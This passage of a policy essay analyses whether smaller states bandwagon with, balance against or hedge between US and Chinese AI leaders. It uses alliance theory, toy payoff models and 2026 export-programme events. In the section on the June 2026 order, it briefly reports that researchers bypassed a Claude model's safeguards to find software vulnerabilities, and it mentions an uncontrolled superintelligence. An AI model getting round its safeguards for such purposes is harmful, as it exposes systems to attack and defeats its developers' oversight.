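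A small state that joins an AI leader for gain fits Schweller's "wave of the future" category better than his "jackal" category. Jackals are revisionist states, a term he reserved for those willing to use military force to change the existing order, and a government can want data centres without wanting to do that. In describing the wave of the future, he argued that many poorer countries had turned to communism because they expected to profit by it, and that the success of the Soviet satellite Sputnik attracted them more than military pressure could have. This is the article's closest example of alignment through a technological lead, but he named no country that changed sides because of Sputnik.

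### Why Walt doubted that rewards buy allies

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt had already tested whether states choose allies for material rewards. He studied superpower aid to the Middle East and concluded that aid by itself does little to win allies. He expected a donor to have the most leverage when it had a monopoly on what it supplied, and neither superpower had one there. When the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union funded it instead. Walt's finding may therefore apply mainly to donors with competitors.

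He did not change his mind about how often states bandwagon. According to a summary of one of his later lectures, in the Saltzman Institute's *Third Annual Kenneth N. Waltz Lecture in International Relations*, prudent states pass the buck when they can, balance when they must and bandwagon "only rarely".

Neither scholar counted cases of bandwagoning for profit. Schweller gave dozens of examples, but he picked them because they fitted his argument. Lauer's ratio of 13 to 1 in favour of balancing does not show how common bandwagoning for profit is, because a government that joined a distant great power purely for money would appear in his data as a balancer.

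The two sides may also have been answering different questions. Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, wrote that recent work by realists like himself did not disconfirm Waltz's claim about balancing. That work added the characteristics of individual states to explain their foreign policies, while Waltz had tried to explain the international system. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, also denied that disagreements among realists showed that their approach was in decline. Power can tend to balance over the long run even if particular states join the stronger side for gain.

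Rewards that do not win a state's support can still stop it from resisting, which may be all an AI leader needs. In their book chapter *Balancing as a commitment problem*, Savic and Shirkey count the spoils that a state forgoes among the costs of balancing. In their basic model, a state balances only if the harm it expects from a rival's growing power is greater than the cost of opposing it. Suppose a government expects 10 units of harm from an AI leader's growth and opposing the leader would cost 7, so it plans to oppose the leader. If the leader then offers technology worth 5, which the government would lose by opposing it, the cost of opposition rises to 12 and the government drops its plan.

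### From conquered land to computer chips

Most of the profit in Schweller's cases came from conquest. The leader took land from a third country and gave some of it away, so its followers gained only if it won. An AI leader offers its own firms' products, which it can sell, ration or withhold. A partner benefits from the first shipment, whether or not the leader defeats its rival. The partner also needs continued supply from the leader, because chips age and closed models stay on their makers' servers.

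Even a state satisfied with the status quo can join an AI leader for profit, because signing a cloud contract doesn't take territory from anyone. But the leader also wants the sale. Napoleon gave up nothing of his own when he handed Bavaria someone else's land, whereas an American chipmaker loses revenue whenever Washington refuses an export licence, and a Chinese competitor may make the sale instead. Customers know this, which makes a threat to withhold chips less believable.

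Subsidies are a closer precedent than land. They are paid in instalments, so both sides have regular chances to reconsider. Louis XIV of France promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year, along with some territory, for joining his attack on the Dutch in 1672. Louis could stop paying, and Charles could stop fighting. Charles made a separate peace in 1674 after Parliament refused him more money for the war.

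### When access can buy alignment

Access can buy alignment only under four conditions:

- The state values the technology.
- The leader can keep it from states that do not cooperate.
- The state has no substitute of similar quality within reach.
- The leader asks for something political in return.

Let *v* be the value of the leader's technology to the state, *p* the chance that it arrives, *u* the value of the best alternative and *c* the value of what the state gives up in the political concession. The state should accept the deal if *pv* − *u* is greater than *c*.

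Suppose a health ministry values an American package at 100 and the best alternative at 70. To accept the American package, its government would have to drop a Chinese supplier, a loss of 20. If delivery is certain, the package is worth 30 more than the alternative, which exceeds the loss, so the government accepts. If the government puts the chance of delivery at 80 percent and expects to get nothing if delivery fails, the advantage shrinks to 10 and it declines. It would also decline if delivery were certain but the alternative improved to 85, which would reduce the advantage to 15.

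Governments value different things. A country with an unreliable electricity supply can do little with 10,000 advanced chips and may get more from training for its officials or from a small model that runs on ordinary computers. An offer that wins over a rich Gulf state may therefore have little effect on Laos.

A leader can most easily exclude other states from advanced chips, which need export licences, and from closed models. It cannot exclude them from a model that anyone can download, so China cannot use a published model to reward its friends. The leader's firms can also undermine exclusion by selling through third countries, which is one reason American officials care about where chips go after the first sale.

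Leaders ask for political favours in return for economic ones. The economists Meyer and Wesseler give two examples from outside AI. The United States has threatened tariffs to deter countries from building payment systems that might weaken the dollar, and China has asked members of the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, to reduce their ties with Taiwan. When a leader asks for nothing, it may earn goodwill or a larger market, but the other government has made no concession that would count as alignment.

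### The objection that this is only trade

A sceptic could say that governments buying AI are simply customers, like the trading port that paid the market price for its chips. From the American side, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use its export programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Washington gains no influence by supporting a sale that would have gone ahead regardless.

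Price and quality explain many of an AI leader's sales to smaller states. But some buyers also drop another supplier, copy the leader's export controls, vote with it in international bodies or sign its declarations, and these concessions may have nothing to do with price or quality.

Some actions are better evidence of alignment than others. Copying export controls is probably the best, because a government that stops its own firms from selling to a third country loses business and gets no better product in return. Dropping a supplier is good evidence if the supplier was cheaper or its equipment was already in place, as Huawei's was at the Emirati company G42, though buyers also switch when two systems work badly together. A government gives up little by casting a vote, and the vote may reflect what it thought anyway. It gives up even less by signing a non-binding text, unless the rival punishes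 it for signing.

Conditions on the product itself are harder to judge. A seller that forbids its customers to pass chips on to China is controlling the use of its own goods, as arms exporters have done for decades. It can still cite the security of the chips if it also wants no Chinese equipment in the data centre where they will run, but not if it demands that the buyer leave WAICO. It makes more sense to treat the buyer's consent as alignment when the condition has less to do with the product.

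A seller can have political aims even when the buyer's are purely commercial. In its April call for proposals, the U.S. Department of Commerce said one aim of its AI export programme was to reduce international dependence on AI developed by adversaries. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists the four criteria for choosing packages: compliance with the programme's requirements, the potential to advance its policy goals, national security and cybersecurity. Price is not one of them. A government that only wanted a good deal can serve Washington's aim without choosing a side, and it may not notice any disadvantage until it wants to buy from China again.

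### What the United States offers

The American AI export programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, because the administration uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described a rollout held back by delays and sometimes by confusion. Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also worried that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the commercial diplomacy involved.

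In mid-November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms, including Microsoft and IBM. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the groups get priority in talks between governments, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. American commercial diplomats will present their packages to foreign buyers as a "menu".

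Most of this help goes to the sellers. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that selection brings government support but not an export contract. A foreign ministry benefits if a licence arrives sooner or a loan makes the package affordable, but it still has to negotiate the price, and a faster review can end in a refusal.

A more flexible version was due to open for applications on 30 November. It lets companies form a group around a single deal and supply only the layers that deal requires. This could suit a government that wants American chips for a national model it already has. Because buyers commit to less than a complete American system, this version may attract more customers but tie each of them less closely to American technology.

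Pax Silica adds promises of investment and easier trade. In April the United States announced plans for a 1,619-hectare site in the Philippines, but gave so few details that the Philippine Daily Inquirer's editorial *Pax Silica* (2026) called for a transparent review. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

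Panama joined Pax Silica in June. Panamá América's *Panamá oficializa su adhesión a Pax Silica para impulsar la innovación* (2026) presented membership as a way to attract foreign investment and create skilled jobs. On 1 September, La Prensa's *Pax Silica* (2026) reported that a project to make technology supply chains more secure would start in Panama. Costa Rica's La Nación appears to describe the same project in *Estados Unidos invertirá hasta $50 millones para rastrear microchips*. It reports that the United States will spend up to $50 million on a digital system for tracing semiconductors and strategic minerals. The United States will try the system in Panama and then extend it to other countries, so Panama may not receive all of the money.

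The system would also help Washington, because officials who can track chips through the Panama Canal are more likely to catch shipments that break American export controls. Much of Panama's reward may therefore be equipment for work that the United States wants done.

Panama's motive is uncertain too. In early 2025 President Trump threatened to take back the canal, and within weeks Panama announced that it was leaving the Belt and Road Initiative. Its government had reason both to fear the United States and to hope for American money. It might have joined Pax Silica for either reason, and the project alone does not show which mattered more.

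### What China offers

China has lent money for digital infrastructure abroad for years. In 2021 Senegal opened a national data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and President Macky Sall ordered the government to move its data there from servers abroad. Cheap loans from the Export-Import Bank of China normally require the borrower to buy at least half of the goods from China, much like the American programme's 51 percent rule for hardware. This favours Chinese firms, but the borrower can still buy American products with other money.

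Chinese AI developers also compete on price. When DeepSeek launched its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces), while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from its o1 model. DeepSeek's price was available to anyone, regardless of their government's position on Taiwan, and R1 was also free to download.

Several of the newer American and Chinese offers exist mainly as announcements:

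| Offer | Size or terms | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| American export packages | Diplomatic help, faster licence reviews and financing referrals for 33 groups of companies | Groups chosen in November 2026; contracts still to be won |
| American single-deal packages | Only the layers that one deal requires | Applications due to open on 30 November 2026 |
| Tracing system starting in Panama | Up to $50 million, with other countries to follow | Announced |
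| Site in the Philippines | 1,619 hectares | Announced in April 2026 |
| Chinese training for developing countries | 5,000 places | Announced |
| Chinese open-weight models | Free to download; the user provides the computers | Available on publication |

A government weighing these offers should discount the announcements to allow for the chance that they come to nothing, as in the health ministry's calculation. Open-weight models do well on that basis because a ministry can download one and test it before deciding anything else.

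Beijing can ration loans and training places, so it can use them to reward governments that cooperate. It cannot ration open models, but they may still help it. A good free model gives countries a better alternative to an American package, so Washington must offer more in return for a political concession. A country may then refuse an American demand for exclusivity even if its government has never done anything for China.

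## How the size and openness of the AI lead change the choice

A government deciding how close to get to an AI leader has to guess how far ahead the leader is and how long it will stay ahead. A bigger lead makes the leader's technology more valuable and opposing the leader less likely to succeed, which are both reasons to join. But it also leaves a follower with fewer ways to leave if the leader treats it badly.

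According to the Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, countries that adopt American or Chinese AI risk data theft, restricted service and worse terms of trade, while those that hold back may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. A bigger lead increases the potential harm from either choice, so it can push a government toward adopting or holding back.

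### Joining, opposing or waiting

Robert Powell, in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), used game theory to work out what a state should do when two others fight. In his model, one of three states may attack either or both of the others. If it attacks only one, the third can join the attacker, join the target or wait. The winners take what the losers had and then bargain over it, each knowing that the other could use force. A state choosing a partner therefore has to consider how it will deal with that partner once their common enemy is gone.

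For a third state choosing between two rivals, the stronger side is more likely to win but will be harder to bargain with afterwards than the weaker side. If the third state waits, it avoids the losses of fighting but then faces a winner that has absorbed the loser's resources.

The choice also depends on returns to scale, meaning how much more two forces achieve together than apart. The third state usually does best to wait when combining forces adds little, but when it adds a lot, staying out becomes dangerous and the state has more reason to pick a side. In Powell's model, states often wait or join the stronger side, and balancing is worthwhile only in narrower circumstances.

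A simplified example shows how the size of a lead affects this trade-off. The first number in each cell is the chance that the state's chosen side wins, and the second is how much the state keeps, out of 100, if it does. The state keeps nothing if its side loses.

| Choice (invented figures) | Modest lead | Large lead | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side with the rival | 50% × 46 = 23 | 20% × 50 = 10 | 1% × 60 = 0.6 |
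| Side with the leader | 70% × 30 = 21 | 90% × 25 = 22.5 | 100% × 8 = 8 |
| Wait | 18 | 15 | 8 |

A smaller state balances against the leader when the lead is modest and bandwagons when the lead is large. When the lead is decisive, the leader no longer needs help and has no reason to reward it, so the smaller state gains no more by joining than by waiting.

Training an AI model has increasing returns, up to a point. Ten countries that each own a tenth of the necessary computing power would get ten mediocre models working separately, but might get one very good model working together. The Oxford Martin proposal that mid-sized economies combine their resources relies on a similar idea. A country with almost no computing power adds little to either side, so by Powell's logic it has less reason to choose one.

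The analogy with war is loose, because nobody has to eliminate the loser of an AI race and a government can buy from both sides during the race.

### When a lead becomes too large to oppose

Powell's states are hypothetical, but Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) studied real ones in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. Their eight cases, mostly from outside modern Europe, span more than 2,000 years and include ancient Assyria, the rise of Rome and China's Warring States. The researchers concluded that the evidence did not fit any theory that predicts a tendency towards balance. Rivals of a rising power often left the fighting to each other, recognised the danger too late or failed to copy the reforms that had made it strong.

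In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, the last of them, had stood aside while Qin destroyed the others. This spared it a war for some years but left it with no allies, and it surrendered almost without a fight.

In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject, including one from the same research project, and concluded that the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory were inconsistent with the evidence. Lauer's finding of many cases of balancing does not contradict this, because many states can balance and still fail to stop the strongest one.

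Fiammenghi argues in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011) that scholars should measure how other states' choices affect the strongest state's security, rather than count how many states take each side. Denmark and Saxony made little difference to Napoleon's security, whereas Austria, Britain and Russia could threaten it.

He then describes how a state's security changes as its power grows. More power makes it safer at first, because it attracts allies and deters enemies. Beyond a certain point, its allies fear its control more than they fear their enemies. Some leave, and neutral states begin to side against it. If the state keeps growing anyway, it may reach an "absolute security threshold", where no coalition can defeat it. Opposition then becomes pointless, and the others bandwagon.

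Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued similarly in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that the United States' lead after the Cold War was too large for other states to balance against. A coalition would have been expensive and hard to organise, and its likely members were closer to each other than to the United States, so each had more reason to worry about its neighbours. Campbell (2014), in *Revisionist Economic Prebalancers and Status Quo Bandwagoners*, calls this a "unipolar threshold", beyond which states stop balancing and begin to bandwagon.

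Critics such as Robert Pape and T.V. Paul replied that states were resisting American power by diplomatic and economic means, which they called soft balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that most of this was ordinary disagreement over policy. The argument is hard to settle partly because nobody can observe the threshold directly. A defender of the theory can explain either outcome by saying that the leader had not yet reached the threshold when states balance and had reached it when they don't. States may also fail to balance because they like the leader or do not feel threatened by it.

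The middle of Fiammenghi's curve describes some AI partners better than the end does. A government that already has enough American help to deter its neighbours gains less from each further American advance, while its dependence on the United States keeps growing. No country has yet passed the absolute threshold in AI models, because Chinese developers are too close behind American ones.

### A short lead that others can copy

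Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model's score on a common index, he looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

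Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. In October it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, so the private ones may be the better guide. Raschka points out that laboratories may also have stronger models they have not released. A government would find it hard to measure a lead that includes those models.

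How much a lag matters depends on what the model is for. A tax office can sort forms with a model that is several months old without much trouble. A cyber defence agency may face attackers with the newest models, so a six-month lag could leave security holes that they know how to find. The leader therefore has more leverage when the customer needs the model to deal with an opponent.

For many other uses, the Chinese alternative is both good and cheap. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot charged half as much for the model as Anthropic, an American AI company, charged for Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi scored 55 on one widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus. A government that has somewhere to run the Chinese model can refuse an American offer with demanding terms and lose only those few points.

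A company can publish a model while withholding some of the capabilities it is able to build. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working code for cyberattacks before the planned release of its weights. A Chinese company, or the Chinese government, could withhold other capabilities in future.

### Why chips strengthen the leader's hold

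Anyone can copy an open model, but running a large one takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier. At one byte per parameter, just holding the model in memory takes 2.8 terabytes, or about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. More compact storage could halve the number of chips, but a government serving millions of people would need many times more.

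Free models increase the value of chips. A ministry that switches from an American closed model to a Chinese open-weight one may need more American chips. If models are easy to replace and chips are not, the United States will have more influence through Nvidia's supply chain than through its model developers.

Scarcity also makes a threat to withhold chips more believable, because a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill can sell the shipment to someone else and lose almost nothing. The customer can't replace the chips as easily if the alternatives are slower or sold out. This leverage would weaken if China made enough good chips to supply other countries, or if new models needed much less computing power.

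### The June 2026 order

The United States has shown how quickly access to closed models can end. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to help them defend against cyberattacks. Three days later, a US export control directive required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

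The order still allowed American citizens to use the models, but they lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and disabled both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small. But if its tests were right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something they could already do with a Chinese one.

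On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Department said exporters no longer needed a licence. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. At the start of July the company was still working with the government to restore Mythos to other partners, including foreign ones.

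Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. In Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), one expert said it would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific. These reactions came in the first few days and don't show whether any government changed its plans.

Still, foreign governments had good reason to notice that the order made no exception for friendly countries, and that American organisations came first when the US government began restoring Mythos. British nationals lost access on the same terms as Chinese ones, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Signing the Pax Silica declaration would not have exempted a country from the order or restored its access to Mythos sooner.

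However, the order was not an attempt to coerce those governments, since Washington demanded nothing from them and they could do nothing to end it. The disruption was limited because few institutions could have depended on a model released three days earlier, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The episode is strong evidence that Washington can withdraw a closed model overnight, but much weaker evidence that it would do so to punish a partner.

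Eighteen days of interruption is about 5 percent of a year, which may be tolerable for a model that is much better than the alternatives, unless the interruption comes during an election or a cyberattack, when even a day would matter. Keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup is a sensible precaution.

Suppose a government values the leader's closed model at 100 and the open-weight backup at 85, and expects to lose access to the closed model 10 percent of the time. The arrangement is worth 90 on average without the backup and 98.5 with it, minus the cost of keeping the backup ready. Open-weight models can therefore make it safer to join an AI leader, as well as easier to refuse. If the leader forbids its partners to use the rival's open-weight models, joining becomes less safe, and states may be more reluctant to do so.

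### If one country gains a decisive lead

A lead of a few months may become important. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori and colleagues (2025) consider a future in which AI does most of the research needed to improve AI. The country with the best AI would then improve it fastest. They expect that country's lead to grow until it has a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else, unless countries agree to stop the race.

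The timing of a smaller state's choice depends on how AI progress speeds up. If two countries' capabilities both double every six months and one is three months behind, it stays three months behind, with about 70 percent of the leader's capability. The leader pulls away only if the doubling time shrinks or the leader finds a way to slow its rival down.

Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In a simple model of this kind, capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left before growth becomes, in theory, infinite. A country three months behind has 89 percent of the leader's capability two years before that point, but only 25 percent one month before it. Real progress would run into limits on chips, energy and experiments before it became infinite, but the same three-month lag could still go from a nuisance to a disaster.

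A smaller state that expects this may ally with one of the superpowers and hope that it wins, which Amadori and colleagues call a "Vassal's Wager". In their account, the wager succeeds only if the patron develops superintelligence first, keeps it under control and avoids a hugely destructive war. If the chances of meeting these conditions were 60, 70 and 80 percent, each given the ones before, the chance of meeting all three would be about one in three. Even then, the smaller state would have no recourse if the patron broke its promises or violated the smaller state's sovereignty.

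They also warn that a superpower that sees itself losing may attack the leader's AI programme while it still can. A follower that hosts the leader's data centres could then become a target. Countries that decline to follow the leader may be no safer from a superintelligence that nobody controls.

A state that bandwagons is also betting that the winner will still have a reason to share. Rome's treatment of Rhodes is a discouraging precedent. In 188 BC Rome gave Rhodes land in Lycia and Caria for its help against the Seleucid king Antiochus III. Twenty years later Rome destroyed the Macedonian monarchy, its last serious rival in Greece. It then took the land back and made Delos a free port, which cut deeply into Rhodes's harbour revenue. Rome was partly punishing Rhodes for offering to mediate in the Macedonian war, but it was free to do so because it no longer needed Rhodes's help.

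After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no rival of similar strength, yet it kept its alliances and let new members into NATO. But it still valued its allies' bases, markets and political support, which a country with superintelligent AI might not need. Amadori and colleagues argue that such a country's followers would depend entirely on its goodwill. Their argument doesn't require showing that the country would be cruel.

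The strongest reply is that AI needs other things to be economically useful. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that most of these things are outside the United States. They include factories, robots, batteries and semiconductor plants, which all become more valuable as AI improves. If that is right, a leader would still need other countries for some time after its AI had overtaken theirs. Competition might also force AI companies to share the gains with their customers through lower prices.

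This argument depends on how fast the leader could build its own factories, and on whether its companies kept competing once the technology became decisive for national security. It is also stronger for South Korea than for Laos. Even for richer countries that hope to control part of the AI supply chain, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI balance of power* raises the question of whether AI sovereignty is a "pipe dream."

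If a smaller state's bargaining power shrinks as the AI leader pulls further ahead, it should bargain early. Fiammenghi suggests that a dominant state may give potential opponents benefits to stop them from balancing, and it has most reason to do this while they can still oppose it effectively. At that stage, a smaller state should ask for things the leader cannot easily take back, such as power stations, factories and trained engineers. A promise of access to future models is worth much less, because the leader would have to keep it after it no longer needed the smaller state's help.

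Forethought considers ways to make such promises last, including placing American data centres where other countries could attack them if the United States broke the deal. The threat would work only if the leader's AI could not defend the data centres or move its work elsewhere before an attack.

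## Taking from both sides, and when that stops paying

A smaller state bargains better when it has another supplier to turn to, and many governments want to keep buying AI from both American and Chinese companies. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, was unusually frank about this at a technology forum in Tashkent on 24 August 2026. He said American companies had the most advanced chips and models, while China had much cheaper open models. "And we would like to have access to both," he added (Eurasianet, *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat*, 2026).

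Hedging of this kind is the main alternative to bandwagoning. A state that hedges may get worse terms from each leader than an exclusive partner would, and it can keep both relationships only while both leaders tolerate this.

### What scholars mean by hedging

In finance, a hedge is a second bet that pays off if the first one goes wrong. An airline that fixes the price of next year's fuel overpays if oil gets cheaper, but avoids a ruinous bill if oil gets much more expensive.

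Evelyn Goh applied the idea to Southeast Asia in *Meeting the China Challenge* (2005). She used it to describe governments that could not decide on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality, and so cultivated a middle position to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. They drew China into trade and regional institutions while encouraging the United States to stay militarily involved in the region.

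In *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), a study of Malaysia and Singapore, Kuik Cheng-Chwee defines hedging as pursuing several policies whose effects are meant to offset one another when stakes are high and uncertainty is great. This requires more than taking a middle position. Some of the policies, such as trade, diplomatic engagement and limited bandwagoning, bring benefits if relations with a rising power go well. Others, such as modest military preparations and efforts to keep other powers involved, reduce the damage if relations go badly. Because Kuik counts limited bandwagoning as part of a hedge, a government can defer to an AI leader on one issue without having joined its side.

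Darren Lim and Zack Cooper objected in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015) that scholars were applying the term "hedging" to almost every state. Nearly every country in Asia trades with China, and many also have security ties with the United States. If that combination counts as hedging, the word no longer distinguishes one state from another. Lim and Cooper restricted it to security behaviour that leaves the great powers unsure how far a state shares their interests. This ambiguity gives the state more autonomy but weaker protection. By their standard, a treaty ally clearly committed to the United States isn't hedging, however much it sells to China.

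Their complaint is fair, but their solution would exclude most AI agreements, which contain no defence commitments. It makes more sense to keep their idea that hedging has a downside. A government that buys American chips and Chinese network equipment is hedging only if one of the leaders objects and it keeps both suppliers anyway. By this test, Kazakhstan's membership of both AI groupings was hardly a hedge in July 2026. It became one in August, when American objections became public, although its memberships had not changed.

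### Hedging as a strategy for middle powers

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends hedging as one of four ways for middle powers to gain more control over AI. The other three are specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two superpowers, and sharing sovereignty with other countries to increase their influence. A government can combine several of these. Kazakhstan, for example, specialises in minerals and energy, which makes its hedging safer because the United States would lose something by expelling it.

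Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, makes a more ambitious case for countries in the middle, calling them "technological swing states" after the American states that either party can win. These countries have real technical capacity and enough flexibility to work with both powers, but they cannot impose rules on others.

Tran argues that a country can gain influence without building the best AI models by running trusted systems of certificates, audits and disclosure rules. Even the developers of a large model cannot fully explain how it produces a given answer, so American and Chinese officials cannot easily verify each other's models by inspecting them and have to rely more on these procedures.

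Tran compares three countries, using network theory to describe their positions, not as a formal model. South Korea, an American ally that sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024, delays and hedges. When the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories without a separate licence each time. Tran compares the waivers to insurance because they gave the companies time before making irreversible investments.

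Singapore works with different powers on different tasks, which Tran calls selective alignment. It specialises in data rules, cybersecurity and AI standards, so it can change partners more easily than a country with many chip factories can. India tries to change the terms of the debate. At the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, it shifted the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

These cases are better evidence of influence over rules than of mediation between Washington and Beijing. South Korea's hedge also depended on waivers from the United States, one of the powers it was hedging between, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. Lim and Cooper would probably not call South Korea a hedger, since it is a treaty ally. All three countries have since signed the Pax Silica declaration, although Singapore has also been invited to join WAICO.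 Tran does not claim a full causal theory and allows that governments may not have planned these strategies in advance.

### How much risk a hedger should accept

The case for hedging weakens as the risk of expulsion grows. Suppose, for illustration, that leader A's technology is worth 10 to a smaller state, leader B's is worth 6, and access to both is worth 12. Having both is worth less than 16 because the leaders offer many of the same things.

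If A expels hedgers with probability *q*, and an expelled state keeps only B's technology, a state that deals with both can expect 12(1 − *q*) + 6*q*, or 12 − 6*q*. It can get 10 from A alone, so hedging is better only if *q* is below 1/3.

In general, with V_A and V_B for the value of each leader's technology alone and V_AB for the value of both, the threshold is:

`q* = (V_AB − V_A) / (V_AB − V_B)`

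The top of the fraction is what the state gains by adding B. The bottom is what it loses if A expels it.

| Situation (invented figures) | A alone | B alone | Both | Hedging pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 12 | 1/3 |
| B publishes better open-weight models | 10 | 9 | 12 | 2/3 |
| A offers exclusive partners a better deal | 11 | 6 | 12 | 1/6 |
| A cuts off all its partners a tenth of the time | 9 | 6 | 11.4 | 4/9 |

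Better open-weight models make expulsion less damaging, which doubles the risk the state can accept even though the value of having both has not changed. In the last row, A is unreliable even towards its exclusive partners, as the United States was in June 2026, so B is more valuable as a backup.

Among other things, the formula leaves out the possibility that B also punishes hedgers. If B expels them with probability *r*, and the two leaders never expel the same state, hedging is worth 12 − 6*q* − 2*r*. With *r* at 1/4, the threshold for *q* falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

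The value of B's technology can also depend on access to A's, since even a free Chinese model needs chips to run on. So the rise from 6 to 9 is realistic only for states that can get computing power elsewhere. An expelled state also has to rebuild whatever it built around A's technology, which could leave it worse off than if it had never dealt with A.

The formula also assumes that A expels hedgers without notice, but a leader will often warn a partner first, and the partner can then drop B and keep the 10 it gets from A. A state that expects a warning can hedge at little risk until one arrives. The risk is serious only if the state ignores the warning or if A punishes it for having hedged at all. B might also retaliate when the state leaves.

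A leader can damage the hedger's alternative instead of threatening the hedger. In January 2020 Britain decided to let the Chinese company Huawei supply part of its 5G network, although American officials had warned that this could affect intelligence sharing. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in Huawei's future equipment, and in July the government ordered operators to remove the company from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Members of the governing party had also been pressing for a ban. But by lowering the value of the Chinese option, the American sanctions seem to have done more to change Britain's decision than the earlier warnings had.

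### From levels of sensitivity to a demand to choose

American officials left more room for hedging at the start of 2026. In January Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, said it was "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy", according to the transcript in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). He expected signatories to discuss what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. He said the United States did not want to integrate its supply chains with a country and then find out that a foreign military owned that country's biggest port. He also wanted partners to discuss dumping, which is selling goods so cheaply that competitors fail.

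When asked at the same event about countries such as Kazakhstan that have close relations with China, Helberg replied that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", as The Times of Central Asia reported, and described his approach as "trust but verify". If applied project by project, this approach would let a partner of both the United States and China refine minerals for American buyers while facing stricter checks on a data centre. However, Helberg also said that American-led systems should become "the global default", which suggested that American tolerance had limits.

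Kazakhstan had joined both groupings by mid-July. On 14 August Martina reported on the State Department's draft letter, in which officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to choose deliberately.

The department planned to send the letter to 35 governments that had endorsed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, describes the statement as a largely symbolic agreement on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States. Only about two dozen countries had joined Pax Silica, so some of the 35 would have received a letter about the obligations of a declaration they had not signed. The draft did not name China. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

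Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* dates the officials' draft to June. If so, Kazakhstan's decision to join WAICO in July could not have prompted it. But Stanciuc describes the draft as undated, and Orda.kz may have confused it with the American statement, which the 35 governments endorsed in June. Stanciuc presents Kazakhstan's double membership as the reason for the draft, which seems more likely.

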